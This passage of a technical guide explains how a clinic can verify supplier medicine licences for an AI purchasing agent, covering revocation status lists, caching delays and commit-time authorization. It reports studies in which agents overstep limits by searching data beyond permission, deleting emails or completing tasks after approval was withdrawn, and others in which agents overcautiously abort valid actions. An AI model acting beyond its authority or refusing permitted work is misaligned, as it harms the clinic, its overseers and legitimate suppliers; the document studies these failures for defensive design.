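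An evaluation covered 25,207 runs by 13 models. The most capable models completed over 90% of the tasks but overreached in 43% to 61% of runs. Overreaching was usually unnecessary, since on 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run by one of eight models finished without it.

Each model's overall rate varied little between rounds of testing, with a standard deviation below 0.02. This alone does not establish a persistent tendency, because with several hundred tasks in each round, independent coin flips on every task would also give a standard deviation of about 0.02. How often the same tasks led to overreach again is more informative. The last column below shows the share of tasks that would have at least one overreach in four rounds if every run of every task carried the same independent risk.

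| Model | Runs with overreach | Tasks with overreach in at least one run | Share expected if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.1% | 66.2% | 97% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60.5% | 72.9% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 43.4% | 56.5% | 90% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.8% | 25.1% | 52% |

The overreach was concentrated in particular tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached on a task at least once, it did so in about 86% of its runs of that task. Because these errors are persistent rather than random, repeating the decision would do little to correct them. Taking the majority of three runs would cut a 2% error rate to about 0.1% if the errors were independent, but it would not help if the model misjudged the same credential every time.

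Cao and colleagues automatically accepted a task only if it triggered overreach in at least two of eight trial runs, and they revised tasks that failed, so the benchmark does not estimate how often agents overreach in ordinary use. A human auditor found that only 70% of 20 sampled tasks had a feasible permitted path, so some agents may have had no permitted way to finish. Because the sample was small, the share of all tasks with such a path could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

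The tasks also concerned an agent's access to data and tools, not its decisions about credentials. The results suggest that a clinic's agent might search the chief pharmacist's mailbox while checking a supplier, but the tasks didn't measure how often it would accept a revoked licence or whether it would disclose too much to another party.

### Policy as versioned code

The clinic can remove most of this variation by writing its policy as program code for a deterministic verifier to apply. Its rule for medicines licences might read:

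*accept if* issuer = national regulator *and* type = wholesale medicines licence *and* order time ≤ expiry *and* status = valid; *otherwise refuse*

The clinic should keep every version of the code, with a number, a date and the name of the person who approved it. When two verdicts differ, staff can then see whether the policy changed between them.

Code can still give inconsistent results if its inputs vary. If a model decides whether an order counts as a medicine, its answer may vary under the same rule, as happened in Ma and colleagues' tests. But a company registration has a type field that code can read directly, so the rule above would have refused the registration on 24 November as it did on 3 November.

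### Errors in model-written policy code

Translating a written policy into code takes technical skill, so a clinic may ask a language model to do it. The model can produce code that works but enforces a different policy. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), the security-critical errors included missing refusal rules and incomplete conditions. Translating the policy in steps, with checks between them, produced fewer of these errors than using a single prompt. Interpreting the written policy was harder than producing the code.

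*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Its system restricted models to a fixed format that software could always compile, but the models still made 31 errors in interpreting the text. In 18 of these, the model recorded only that one thing belonged to another and left out the permission or duty that the sentence stated. For example, the code for a clinic's policy might list a pharmacist as a member of the purchasing group but omit that members may approve new suppliers.

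The system checked for such errors by translating the code back into plain language and comparing the result with the original sentence. This caught 26 of the 31 errors, or 24 when a model from another family did the comparison. The errors it missed dropped a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording. For example, "Accept an unexpired licence from the national regulator" looks much like the clinic's rule but omits the condition about revocation.

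Code with that omission would accept every revoked licence, whereas a model reading the full policy might accept only a few. But a single test with a revoked licence would expose the error in the code. A person who understands the policy should choose the test cases, since a model that misread the rule could repeat the mistake in its tests. *Privacy Conductor* likewise recommends that models only draft access labels and that an accountable authority approve them. Without that approval, one arbitrary answer from the model becomes permanent policy.

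### Restating the policy at each decision

If a model still has to judge part of a case, the software can give it the full policy each time. Chen reinserted the rule after every summary, which brought violations back to 0% and added about 47 tokens. Rules in the system prompt also remained effective when the software did not summarize that prompt.

Other experiments found smaller benefits from restating the rule. In a test by Wang and colleagues, a user told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without permission. The agent deleted emails in none of 100 sessions before a summary, but in 30 of 100 afterwards. Repeating the instruction in the next message reduced this to 13. In one session without the repeated instruction, the summary had described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, which suggests that a restated rule may conflict with a misleading summary.

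*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared different reminders in 1,200 conversations where models played students with ADHD. Repeating the full character description reduced drift by 35% to 38%, and a short reminder of it reduced drift by 22% to 27%. An instruction aimed at the specific behaviour that had drifted reduced it by 87%, but nothing eliminated drift. Playing a character differs from applying a licence rule, but the results suggest that repeating the full policy would work better than telling an agent to "remember the policy".

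The clinic would be safer if it started a new model call for each decision, giving the model the current policy, the credential record and the order, but not the negotiation or its summary. This would remove the effects of conversation length and compaction, but chance and model updates could still change the verdict.

### Fixed test credentials

The clinic can detect those remaining changes by keeping a set of test credentials with known correct verdicts. The set should include a valid licence, a revoked one, an expired one, one from an untrusted issuer and a company registration. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends fixing the model version where possible, rerunning a test suite after any update, and including cases chosen to reveal changes in characteristic behaviour. The clinic should also rerun its set after changing the prompt, the tools or the model that writes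 summaries. In Chen's experiments, GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

Evaluators need to score acceptances and refusals separately. In *Privacy Conductor*, GPT-5.4-mini correctly classified 87.8% of 214 cases under a US health privacy law, but it labelled 11 of the 20 prohibited cases as permitted. A clinic that tested its agent mostly on valid licences could similarly report high accuracy even if the agent accepted half the invalid ones.

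Each credential in the test set also needs repeated runs, because even fifty correct verdicts in a row are compatible with an error rate of about 6%. If the agent judges credentials late in long conversations, some of the runs need to test it there. Scheduled runs between known updates can also catch changes that the provider does not announce, but only if those changes affect credentials similar to the ones in the test set.

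### Logged verdicts

The tests do not show what happened on real orders, so the clinic also needs a log. The verifier keeps a record of its checks, and for every decision, ordinary code should add the policy version, the model version, the length of the conversation, the number of summaries so far and the verdict. The code should also save the exact text the model received, with any secrets removed.

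Suppose the log for 24 November shows the same policy and model as on 3 November, but a summary was made between the two dates. Staff can replay the saved request many times with the summary unchanged, then many times with the licence rule restored. If the agent often accepts the company registration in the first set of runs and almost never in the second, the missing rule is the likely cause. If the rates are similar, the clinic should look for another cause.

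Without replays, a change in the log is harder to interpret. The share of accepted credentials may rise because more suppliers have valid licences. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, propose a way to measure drift from prompts and responses alone, without known correct answers, but they have not yet tested how reliably it detects faults. The clinic still has to check a sample of logged verdicts, including refusals, against its policy. An agent that has become too strict turns away licensed suppliers, and those refusals leave no order for anyone to question.

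## How do expiry and revocation checks get left out?

The revocation lookup that the clinic's agent left out on 15 December is easy to omit. A revoked licence still has a valid signature, so it passes the signature check. The lookup is a separate call to another server that the model has to request, and the order goes through without it. If the regulator has revoked 1% of the licences that suppliers present, an agent that never looks them up still makes the right decision 99% of the time. A clinic that judges its agent by completed orders will hardly notice the missing lookups, and a developer who trains an agent on completed tasks may reward it for skipping the lookup.

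An expiry date is harder to overlook because it is in the licence itself, but the agent has to compare it with today's date. A language model has no clock, so the date has to come from the prompt or a tool. A model that guesses the date from its training data, which ended months earlier, will probably guess too early and may then treat an expired licence as current. A supplied date can also become outdated. If a negotiation opens on 29 December and the prompt still gives that date on 2 January, the model will treat a licence that expired on 31 December as having two days left.

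The TU Berlin evaluation reports no rate for skipped status lookups. A direct test would give an agent valid, expired and revoked licences that are otherwise alike, make the status server unreachable in some runs, and record the tool calls as well as the orders. If the calls weren't recorded, a run with a valid licence would look the same whether or not the agent checked the licence's status.

### Four ways to miss a revocation

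On 15 December the agent made no call. An agent can also check only some of a credential's status entries. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025), the W3C standard for publishing revocations, gives the example of an employee credential with two status entries, one for revocation and one for temporary suspension. If a supplier's licence has two entries and the agent checks only the first, it can receive the answer "valid" even though the regulator has suspended the supplier.

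If the call fails, the model may order anyway because "status service unavailable" reads like a technical nuisance and the task is otherwise complete.

An agent can also reuse an old answer. Suppose it looked up the licence on 28 November and received "valid". That result is still in the conversation on 10 December, and the model may rely on it instead of checking again. Ordinary software can discard a stored answer after a set time, but a conversation has no such limit. Summarising the conversation makes this worse if the summary keeps "licence verified" and drops the date.

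Finally, an agent may receive the right answer and fail to act on it, as when the supplier's agent explained away the word "revoked". The answer can also be confusing. In the W3C procedure, software sets a field called "valid" to false whenever the status is not zero, even if the status only means that a newer version of the credential is available and does not invalidate the old one. A model that has often seen a harmless "false" may pay less attention to one that matters.

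### How a status list works

A regulator could answer a separate question about each licence, but it would then learn which clinic was dealing with which supplier, and when. A status list avoids this by giving the status of many licences at once. Besides the W3C standard there is a version from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026), in *Token Status List (TSL)*, describe in a draft that is awaiting publication. The two work in much the same way:

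1. When the regulator issues a licence, it assigns the licence a position in a list. It writes the position and the list's web address into the licence before signing it.

2. The regulator keeps a row of bits, one for each licence. A 0 means valid and a 1 means revoked.

3. It compresses the row, adds the time of issue, signs the result and publishes it. It should also add an expiry time for the list and a caching period, which tells verifiers how long to reuse a copy before they fetch a new one.

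4. The clinic's verifier reads the address and the position from the licence and downloads the list.

5. It checks the list's signature and dates. In the IETF version, it also checks that the list names the same address as the licence, so that nobody can substitute another genuine list.

6. It decompresses the row and reads the bit at the licence's position. If the position lies beyond the end of the row, the verifier has no status and must not treat the licence as valid.

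Suppose the regulator has licensed 16 wholesalers, numbered 0 to 15, and the supplier is number 13. Wholesaler 3 lost its licence some time ago.

| List published on | Bits 0 to 7 | Bits 8 to 15 | Bit 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 (valid) |
| 2 December | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 (revoked) |

Computers store bits in groups of eight, called bytes. Since 13 = 8 + 5, the supplier's bit is at position 5 of the second byte, counting from 0. The IETF version counts positions from the right of each byte, so the second byte of the December list is 00100000. The W3C version counts from the left, so a program that applies its order to the IETF list finds a 0 at position 5 and accepts the revoked licence. Both specifications warn about reading the wrong bit, and Looker and colleagues supply sample lists for testing. A clinic should run those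 tests on any verification code, particularly if a model wrote it, because a deterministic verifier with this fault will make the same error on every lookup.

Real lists are much longer. By default, the W3C procedure rejects any list with fewer than 131,072 entries, which take up 16 kilobytes. If the regulator has revoked only a handful of licences, the list compresses to a few hundred bytes for the clinic to download. The length protects privacy because the regulator can see that someone fetched the list, but not which entry they wanted. A regulator that wanted to track a particular supplier could still put that supplier's licence on a separate list.

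The clinic can also keep reading the supplier's entry long after the last order. Longley and colleagues suggest that issuers could end this monitoring by replacing credentials every few months and giving each new one a different position.

Under the W3C standard, an issuer can lift a suspension but cannot undo a revocation. A regulator that revoked a licence by mistake would therefore have to issue a new one, and a supplier would be wrong to promise that the old entry "will be corrected on Monday".

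### How long a revoked licence can still pass

Even a verifier that never skips a lookup will accept a revoked licence for a while. Let *d* be the longest time the regulator takes to enter a decision in its system, *P* the interval between published lists, and *T* the time for which the clinic reuses a list after downloading it. In the worst case, the regulator enters the decision just after publishing a list, so the old list stays current for another *P*. The clinic downloads the old list just before the new one appears, and then reuses it for *T*. The licence can therefore pass for up to

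*d* + *P* + *T*

Suppose the regulator takes up to 4 hours to enter a decision and publishes its list at midnight and noon, and the caching period is 12 hours, as in an example from Looker and colleagues. The bound is then 4 + 12 + 12 = 28 hours. If the regulator decides at 8:01 on 1 December, the decision reaches its system at 12:01 and misses the noon list. The clinic downloads the noon list at 23:59 and relies on it until 11:59 the next day.

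The clinic can shorten this by counting the caching period from when the regulator issued the list. It would then discard the noon list at midnight, no matter how late it downloaded the list. Looker and colleagues recommend this for critical uses. Otherwise they prefer counting from the download, because verifiers that count from the time of issue would all contact the server at once.

The table assumes that each list expires 48 hours after the regulator issues it.

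| What the clinic does | Longest time the licence can pass | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces a list 12 hours after downloading it | *d* + *P* + *T* | 28 hours |
| Replaces a list 12 hours after its issue | *d* + the larger of *P* and *T* | 16 hours |
| Uses a list until it expires | *d* + lifetime of the list | 52 hours |
| Never looks up the status | Until the licence expires | Almost 31 days |

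A clinic can end up in the third row without choosing it. Neither specification forbids the clinic from using the old list until it expires if the server is down when the caching period ends. The W3C version also lets the supplier send a signed copy of the list with the licence, so that the clinic doesn't have to contact the regulator. A dishonest supplier would send the last list from before the revocation. The clinic therefore needs its own limit on a list's age, measured from when the list was issued.

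The example list with the 12-hour caching period expires 7,000 days, or about 19 years, after issue. The list only illustrates the format, but a program that enforced the expiry time and ignored the caching period would accept it until 2042. Mixing up units can cause a similar error, because the IETF version gives the caching period in seconds and the W3C version gives it in milliseconds. Twelve hours is 43,200,000 milliseconds, and a program that read this number as seconds would reuse the list for 500 days.

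### Web browsers and unreachable servers

Browsers have faced the same choice for years. A website presents a certificate, a credential that links its name to a public key, and the browser verifies it. The issuer, called a certificate authority, can revoke the certificate before it expires. Browsers used to query the authority about a certificate during the visit, often through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

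When a certificate authority's server does not answer a revocation query made over OCSP (Online Certificate Status Protocol), a browser can fail closed by treating the certificate as invalid, or fail open by treating it as valid. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* calls these "hard fail" and "soft fail". According to *How Do Browsers Handle Revoked SSL/TLS Certificates?*, an overview from the certificate authority SSL.com, OCSP queries failed so often that browsers generally chose soft fail. Some queries could not succeed, for instance when a Wi-Fi network blocked all traffic except its login page until the user logged in.

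Soft fail defeats much of the purpose of checking, because an attacker who controls the connection between the browser and the website can usually block the status query too. text/plain's *Certificate Revocation in Microsoft Edge* (2022) gives this as one reason why Edge followed Chrome in 2018 and stopped making online checks for most certificates by default. The checks also revealed to certificate authorities which sites people visited, and added delays of tens of milliseconds to tens of seconds.

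Browsers have since moved towards revocation lists downloaded in advance. Firefox introduced CRLite on desktop computers with version 137, due in April 2025 according to Feisty Duck's *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking* (2025). Mozilla reports that CRLite keeps all certificate revocations on the user's computer and downloads about 300 kilobytes of updates a day. The browser can then check a certificate without telling anyone which site the user is visiting. Mozilla claimed in *CRLite*, its technical account of the system, that Firefox was the only browser with revocation checks that were fast, comprehensive and private. Other browsers stored only a small fraction of revocations and had to guess which ones mattered most.

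Protection still varied between browsers in 2025, according to one user's observation of a single test site with a revoked certificate. In *Information on macOS tracking/updating of CRLs*, a question on Apple's developer forum, the user reported that Chrome and Firefox usually blocked the site, but Safari did not, even on a fresh installation of macOS.

A clinic can fail closed more easily than a browser can. It places only a few orders a day and can often wait an hour, while people visit many websites a day and may switch browsers if pages don't open. A browser must also handle certificates from many authorities, but the clinic needs only one list from one regulator and can keep a copy, as Firefox does.

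### One call for the whole check

The clinic can give its agent a single tool that takes a licence and an order and runs every check. The tool has no option to test only the signature, and it can return "accept" only after it has read a status bit from a sufficiently recent list. The ordering tool should run this check itself, because the agent could otherwise skip the call.

If a tool's rule is "refuse if the status is revoked", an order goes through when the lookup fails, because the error message does not contain the word "revoked"; the rule "accept only if the status is valid" would stop it. In the W3C procedure, a failed download produces an error rather than a status, so a program that catches the error and continues also lets the order through without a status check.

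This design needs a policy that specifies which types of credential must have a status. W3C lets issuers leave out status information, and a genuine company registration may have none, so a tool that demanded a status for every document would refuse honest suppliers. But the tool must refuse a medicines licence if the pointer to the status list is missing. W3C encourages issuers to let holders hide that pointer when it could help others track them, and a supplier with a revoked licence would have good reason to hide it.

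### Refusing when the status is unknown

Failing closed delays some of the clinic's orders during outages. If the status server is unreachable for three hours a month, or about 0.4% of the time, and the clinic contacts it for each order, about 4 in 1,000 orders will have to wait. Failing open would let those four through, and if 1% of suppliers had revoked licences, an order from one of them would very rarely be among the four. But a supplier with a revoked licence can resend its offer every hour until one arrives during an outage.

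The clinic can avoid most of these refusals by fetching a new list well before it has to discard the old one. If it tries to download a new list every 6 hours and accepts each copy for 12 hours after downloading it, an outage of less than 6 hours causes no refusals. The 28-hour bound stays the same because the 12-hour limit hasn't changed.

*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a system, run by Kroehl's company, that refuses an agent's credential when it cannot reach the revocation service. The system records refusals but leaves the verifier's owner to act on them, so a clinic that used it would still need a block in its ordering tool.

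The clinic could also vary the check with the risk. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper by executives of the identity company ChainIT, uses the risk of a transaction to determine whether the verifier can rely on a stored status or must make a live lookup. A clinic might use its stored list for a repeat order of bandages and download a new one before a first order of opioids. With a status list, however, a live lookup returns only the latest published list. It removes *T* from the calculation but not *d* or *P*, so the bound falls from 28 hours to 16.

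Live lookups also reveal more than stored copies, because each download shows the server that the clinic is about to deal with someone on the list. A stored copy refreshed on a fixed schedule reveals nothing about individual orders. Longley and colleagues recommend stored copies and relays that hide who is asking. Storing copies for longer improves privacy and lets the clinic keep checking through longer outages, but it also gives a revoked licence more time to pass the check.

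### Short-lived licences

The regulator could remove the need for a lookup by issuing licences that last only 24 hours and refusing to renew any it has withdrawn. The verifier then only needs to compare the expiry time with a reliable clock. If the regulator takes up to 4 hours to enter a decision and renews the licence just before doing so, a withdrawn licence can pass for up to 28 hours after the decision. This is the same limit as in the status-list example, but the verifier doesn't have to remember to query a status server.

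Most of the extra work falls on the regulator. With 5,000 wholesalers, it would have to sign about 1.8 million licences a year instead of 5,000 annual ones. Looker and colleagues mention this burden on issuers as the drawback of short lifetimes. If the regulator's signing system stopped working for more than a day, no wholesaler would have a valid licence. Renewing licences after 12 hours would give the regulator at least 12 hours to repair the system before any licence expired.

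Short lifetimes also help when the issuer never revokes anything. In *Managed TLS Under Migration*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) moved test websites away from four hosting platforms that had managed their certificates. Every platform kept presenting the old certificate until it expired, and none revoked it, so even a perfect revocation lookup would have found nothing wrong. Such platforms typically renew certificates every 60 to 90 days, so a former host could still impersonate a site for weeks.

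### Separate results for expired, revoked and unreachable

If the verification tool returns only "failed", the model has to guess why, and the supplier's agent can offer an explanation. If the tool returns a separate result for each cause of failure, the clinic's software can respond to each one, and the model can tell the supplier what to do next.

| Result | What the clinic's software does |
|---|---|
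| Valid | Allows the order if the other checks pass |
| Expired | Refuses and asks the supplier for a renewed licence |
| Suspended | Refuses until the regulator lifts the suspension |
| Revoked | Refuses and alerts a member of staff |
| Status unreachable | Refuses for now and tries again |

*BVI* (Pothapala, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scheme for calls from people who claim to represent the recipient's bank. The recipient's phone gives the caller's credential a score of 1.0 if every check passes, 0.5 if it cannot determine the revocation status, 0.2 if the credential is outside its validity period, and 0.0 if only an attack could explain the failure. Only 1.0 counts as verified, and no other evidence can make up for a lower score. The lower scores are used to explain the refusal, since an expired credential often belongs to an honest employee who has not renewed it.

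All 27 of the project's automated tests passed, but none was devoted to an unreachable status. Twenty-six concerned the ten kinds of dishonest call, and the last checked a summary of coverage. The researchers also did not test whether people understand the different messages. The extra results give the clinic more cases to program and test, and it must make sure that only "valid" lets an order through.

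Treating expiry leniently can also let a revocation go unnoticed. Under the IETF rules, a verifier checks the expiry date before the status, and normally stops if the credential has expired. On 5 January, the tool would report the supplier's licence as "expired" without discovering that the regulator had revoked it on 1 December. If the supplier's agent then said that the renewal was in the post, the clinic might keep the account open. The rules allow further checks when a particular use needs them, so the clinic can have its verifier look up the status of expired licences too. It should do so promptly, because the regulator may take a status list offline once every licence on it has expired.

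## What if a credential is revoked after it was checked?

An agent can run every check, act on correct results and still order from a supplier whose licence has been revoked. Suppose that at 11:30 on 1 December the clinic's agent looks up the supplier's licence and finds it valid. The agent then compares pack sizes and waits for a pharmacist to confirm the quantities. At noon the regulator revokes the licence and immediately updates its status record. The agent places the order at 12:30. This breaks the clinic's policy, which requires the supplier to have an unrevoked licence when the agent orders.

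Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. The gap adds to the delays from publishing and caching a status list. If *g* is the time from the lookup to the order, a revoked licence can pass for up to

*d* + *P* + *T* + *g*

With a one-hour gap, the earlier bound of 28 hours becomes 29.

Most experiments on this gap concern approvals, not signed credentials. An approval is a person's permission for a particular action. The timing problem is the same, but a person can withdraw an approval within minutes, so approvals probably change more often than licences.

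### How often a revocation falls in the gap

With licences, this would hardly ever happen by coincidence. If the regulator revokes 1% of licences a year, at random times, the chance that it revokes a particular one in a given hour is 0.01 / 8,760, or about one in 900,000. If the order waits three days for a signature, the chance rises to about one in 12,000.

Gaps between checking something and relying on it are common. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 multi-step tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. In 56 of them, one step read something that a later step assumed was unchanged. Rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans only reduced the number of risky plans from 55 to 53. Joining the two steps into a single tool cut the average time between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, because the model no longer had to read the first result before requesting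 the second step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) deals with the same gap in agents that use web browsers, where a page can change after the agent looks at it but before it clicks.

Shortening the gap between checking a credential and acting on it helps when revocations arrive at random, but not when someone can make one fall inside the gap. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using a database with 16 kinds of operation, such as granting a role or deleting a file. When changes arrived at random, a check just before the write left at most 0.2% of writes unsafe. When the researchers forced each change to occur between the check and the write, 45.5% were unsafe, the same as with no check. A supplier usually can't choose when the regulator acts, but it may know that a revocation is coming. It can then present its licence early and draw out the negotiation.

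### Permission withdrawn in the middle of a task

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested what agents do when they lose permission partway through a task. Agents running on five models did 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change to a service's records. The prompt allowed a change only while the owner's approval and the conditions under which the owner gave it still held. After the agent's first preparation step or write, the test software withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions.

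In some runs the agent received no signal, in others a notice of the change arrived with the result of the preparation step, and in others the agent could query a status tool at any time. Each combination of model and signal had 36 runs with a change. The table counts the runs in which the agent completed the task without authority.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Queried the tool after the change |
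|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Fable's figures cover only the runs that Anthropic's API answered. The API refused many others under a cyber-misuse category that also catches harmless security work. It refused every run of three tasks and none of six others, so the answered runs are not a representative sample.

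Carelessness can explain only some of the unauthorized completions in the runs without a signal. In 22 of those 36 runs, the approval itself or the agent's permission to continue on that path had changed, and nothing the agent could read would have revealed it. An agent that checked again could have seen the change in the other 14, but GPT-5.6 Sol still completed 8 of those tasks without authority, Sonnet 9, Qwen 11 and Gemma 13.

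A notice stopped GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet and Fable almost every time, although 36 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 10%. Qwen did worst, mostly because it acted before any notice could arrive. In 12 of its 15 unauthorized completions, it sent the write together with the preparation request.

The status tool made a large difference only for GPT-5.6 Sol, which queried it after the change in all but two runs. Sonnet and Fable, which obeyed every notice, queried the tool in fewer than half of their runs. Sonnet's unauthorized completions fell only from 30 to 22. In at least three runs, Fable queried the tool and still completed the task without authority, perhaps because it queried only after the write. These results are another reason for the clinic's ordering tool to run the lookup itself.

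Warnings can also make agents too cautious. In a simpler test, Santos-Grueiro showed the models a validation result and let them only commit or abort. GPT-5.6 Sol committed 4 of 215 actions marked invalid but also aborted all 54 valid ones. Sonnet committed none of the invalid actions and 22 of the 54 valid ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated reason was the need for another check, which the test did not permit. A clinic's agent should be able to check again, or it may turn away licensed suppliers.

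### Full credit for unauthorized changes

Tests of whether an agent finishes its work can miss this failure entirely. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks (an address change, a return and a cancellation) from τ-bench, an established benchmark, and added an account permission that its owner could revoke. When the revocation came just before the agent's first change, GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet, Fable and Gemma each completed all three tasks without authority. The benchmark's official scorer gave all 12 runs full credit because it compares only the contents of the database. When the agents checked the permission's status and learned it had been revoked, they did not make the change.

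Coding agents did the same when asked to fix two old bugs in a software library and publish the result. The approval to publish disappeared after they had read it. When the publishing service checked only the state of the code, GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet and Fable published in all 12 of their runs, and the code passed its tests every time.

A service that also checked the approval refused all 12 attempts to publish. In 11 of these runs, the agent followed its instructions and published to a staging area for which it had separate permission. In the other run, it stopped. A clinic could similarly name a second supplier for its agent to try after a refusal, as long as the agent checks that supplier's licence too.

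### Approvals in released products

Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 security advisories (public notices of software flaws) for the agent OpenClaw and the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code. The makers have fixed all 17 flaws.

In 12 cases, the approval did not cover what the product executed, even though nothing had changed since the approval. Claude Code, for example, could run a different version of a plugin from the one the user had approved, because a branch of the code had the same name. OpenClaw could run a command on a different machine from the one it was approved for. A clinic's ordering system would have the same fault if it accepted a check of one company's licence for an order from a sister company.

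In the other five, the approval stayed valid after something it depended on had changed. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) describes one case, in which a user of OpenClaw could approve a command that ran a script. If someone then rewrote the script without changing the command, OpenClaw would run the new contents under the old approval. In another case, OpenClaw carried out a queued action even though its owner had tightened the policy while the action was waiting.

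The 17 advisories show that such flaws reach released products, but not how common they are, because 13 of the advisories concern OpenClaw. None involves a signed licence.

Some frameworks are designed without a second check before the agent acts. LangChain, which ran half of the TU Berlin prototype, has a component that pauses an agent until a person approves its next action. Once the person approves, version 1.4.4 executes the action without rereading the approval or the record it concerns. In 23 test runs where the owner changed something during the pause, LangChain applied all 28 pending writes. The model had no turn between the change and the write, so neither a notice nor a status tool could have helped.

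Notices can also arrive late. Microsoft runs a system that tells services such as Exchange and Teams when an organisation dismisses an employee or a user resets a password. Microsoft aims for an almost immediate response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes, long enough for an agent to place an order.

### Checking and ordering in one operation

The remedy is to check the authorization again in the same indivisible operation that makes the change. Santos-Grueiro calls this commit-time authorization, because programmers say that a change "commits" when it takes effect. The service that makes the change looks for one justification with up to five parts:

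| Part | What it must establish | For the clinic's order |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone entitled to approve this exact action has done so and has not withdrawn the approval | The pharmacist's approval |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The licence is unexpired and unrevoked, and the order has not changed |
| Dependencies | Any earlier steps are complete | The stock count is finished |
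| Binding | The request matches what the person approved | Same supplier, product, quantity and price |
| Eligibility | The agent may still take this route | Nobody has cancelled the purchase |

Every policy requires a grant and a binding, and its author decides which of the other parts an action needs. The clinic's ordering service would then work as follows:

1. The agent sends the exact order and the numbers of any approvals that might cover it. It does not supply the evidence itself, since a model could miscopy or invent it.

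2. The service gets signed statements about those approvals, the licence and the order from the systems that keep these records.

3. It locks the records, so that nobody can change them for the next few milliseconds.

4. It looks for one approval for which every required part holds at that moment.

5. If it finds one, it places the order. Otherwise it refuses. It then releases the lock.

If the pharmacist withdraws the approval before the lock, the service refuses the order. If she tries during the lock, her withdrawal has to wait until the order has been created. The agent's earlier check may save it wasted work, but the order no longer depends on that check. If a second pharmacist has separately approved the same order, the order can go ahead on that approval.

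In Santos-Grueiro's tests, services that worked this way made no unauthorized changes, but that result was guaranteed because the services and the test applied the same rule. The results on delay and refusals are more informative. Compared with a simpler direct check, the design added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took 47 to 57 milliseconds, and it refused none of the permitted changes in the 18 service tasks.

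Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, tested a similar mechanism on 10,302 actions, with simulated changes between the decision and the act. Checking only at the time of the decision let through all 4,403 actions that had since become invalid. A full check at the time of the act blocked all of them and allowed all 5,899 valid actions.

### Which changes should stop an order

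The simplest recheck tests whether anything in a record has changed since the agent read it. It would stop the clinic's order even if the supplier had only updated its telephone number. Zheng and colleagues compared this with a check of only the facts on which an action depended. Both prevented every unsafe write under the conditions the researchers had declared, but the check for any change blocked 80% of actions after harmless changes, while the check of particular facts blocked none.

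For the first kind of check, ordinary software should store which version of the record the agent read. When the models supplied the version number, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, mostly because a small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals. When software stored the number, there were no unsafe writes.

The wording of a refusal also affects whether the agent tries again. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different explanations after blocking an action that was no longer safe. When the models were told only that there was a new version and were given possibly outdated data, they tried the same action again in 48.2% of cases. When they were told which condition had failed and its current value, they did so in 1.6%. The block held either way, but the clinic's agent would make far fewer pointless retries if it were told "licence revoked on 1 December"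 instead of "record changed".

### Two approvals that combine into a permission nobody gave

A service can authorize something that nobody has approved even if every fact it checks is current. Santos-Grueiro's example is a support ticket, but a purchase order works equally well. The clinic's draft order is at version 7, and a pharmacist gives approval 3 for it. The supplier then raises the price, which makes the draft version 8. A manager gives approval 4 for version 8, sees the new total and withdraws that approval, but nobody withdraws approval 3.

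| | Still in force? | Given for the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |
| Either of the two | Yes | Yes |

A carelessly written program checks whether any approval is in force and finds approval 3. It then checks whether any approval names the current version and finds approval 4. Both results are correct, but the order goes through at the higher price, which the pharmacist never saw and the manager rejected.

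The program has confused two conditions that differ only in the order of their terms. In symbols, where *J* is an approval and *k* is one of the required parts, it checks that

for every *k* there is a *J* such that *J* satisfies *k*

when it should check that

there is a *J* such that, for every *k*, *J* satisfies *k*

Enforcing the second condition requires each signed statement to carry the number of the approval it belongs to, and the service to reject any set with mixed numbers. In a test built around this case, the software refused the change when it applied this rule and made the change when it didn't. Santos-Grueiro found this failure only in constructed cases, and none of the 17 advisories describes it.

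The same mistake is possible with credentials. Suppose a supplier selling human medicines presents a revoked licence for them and a valid licence for veterinary products. A verifier that checks whether any licence is unrevoked, and then separately whether any licence covers the goods, will accept the supplier's credentials. It has to confirm that a single licence passes every check.

### Reservations across two organisations

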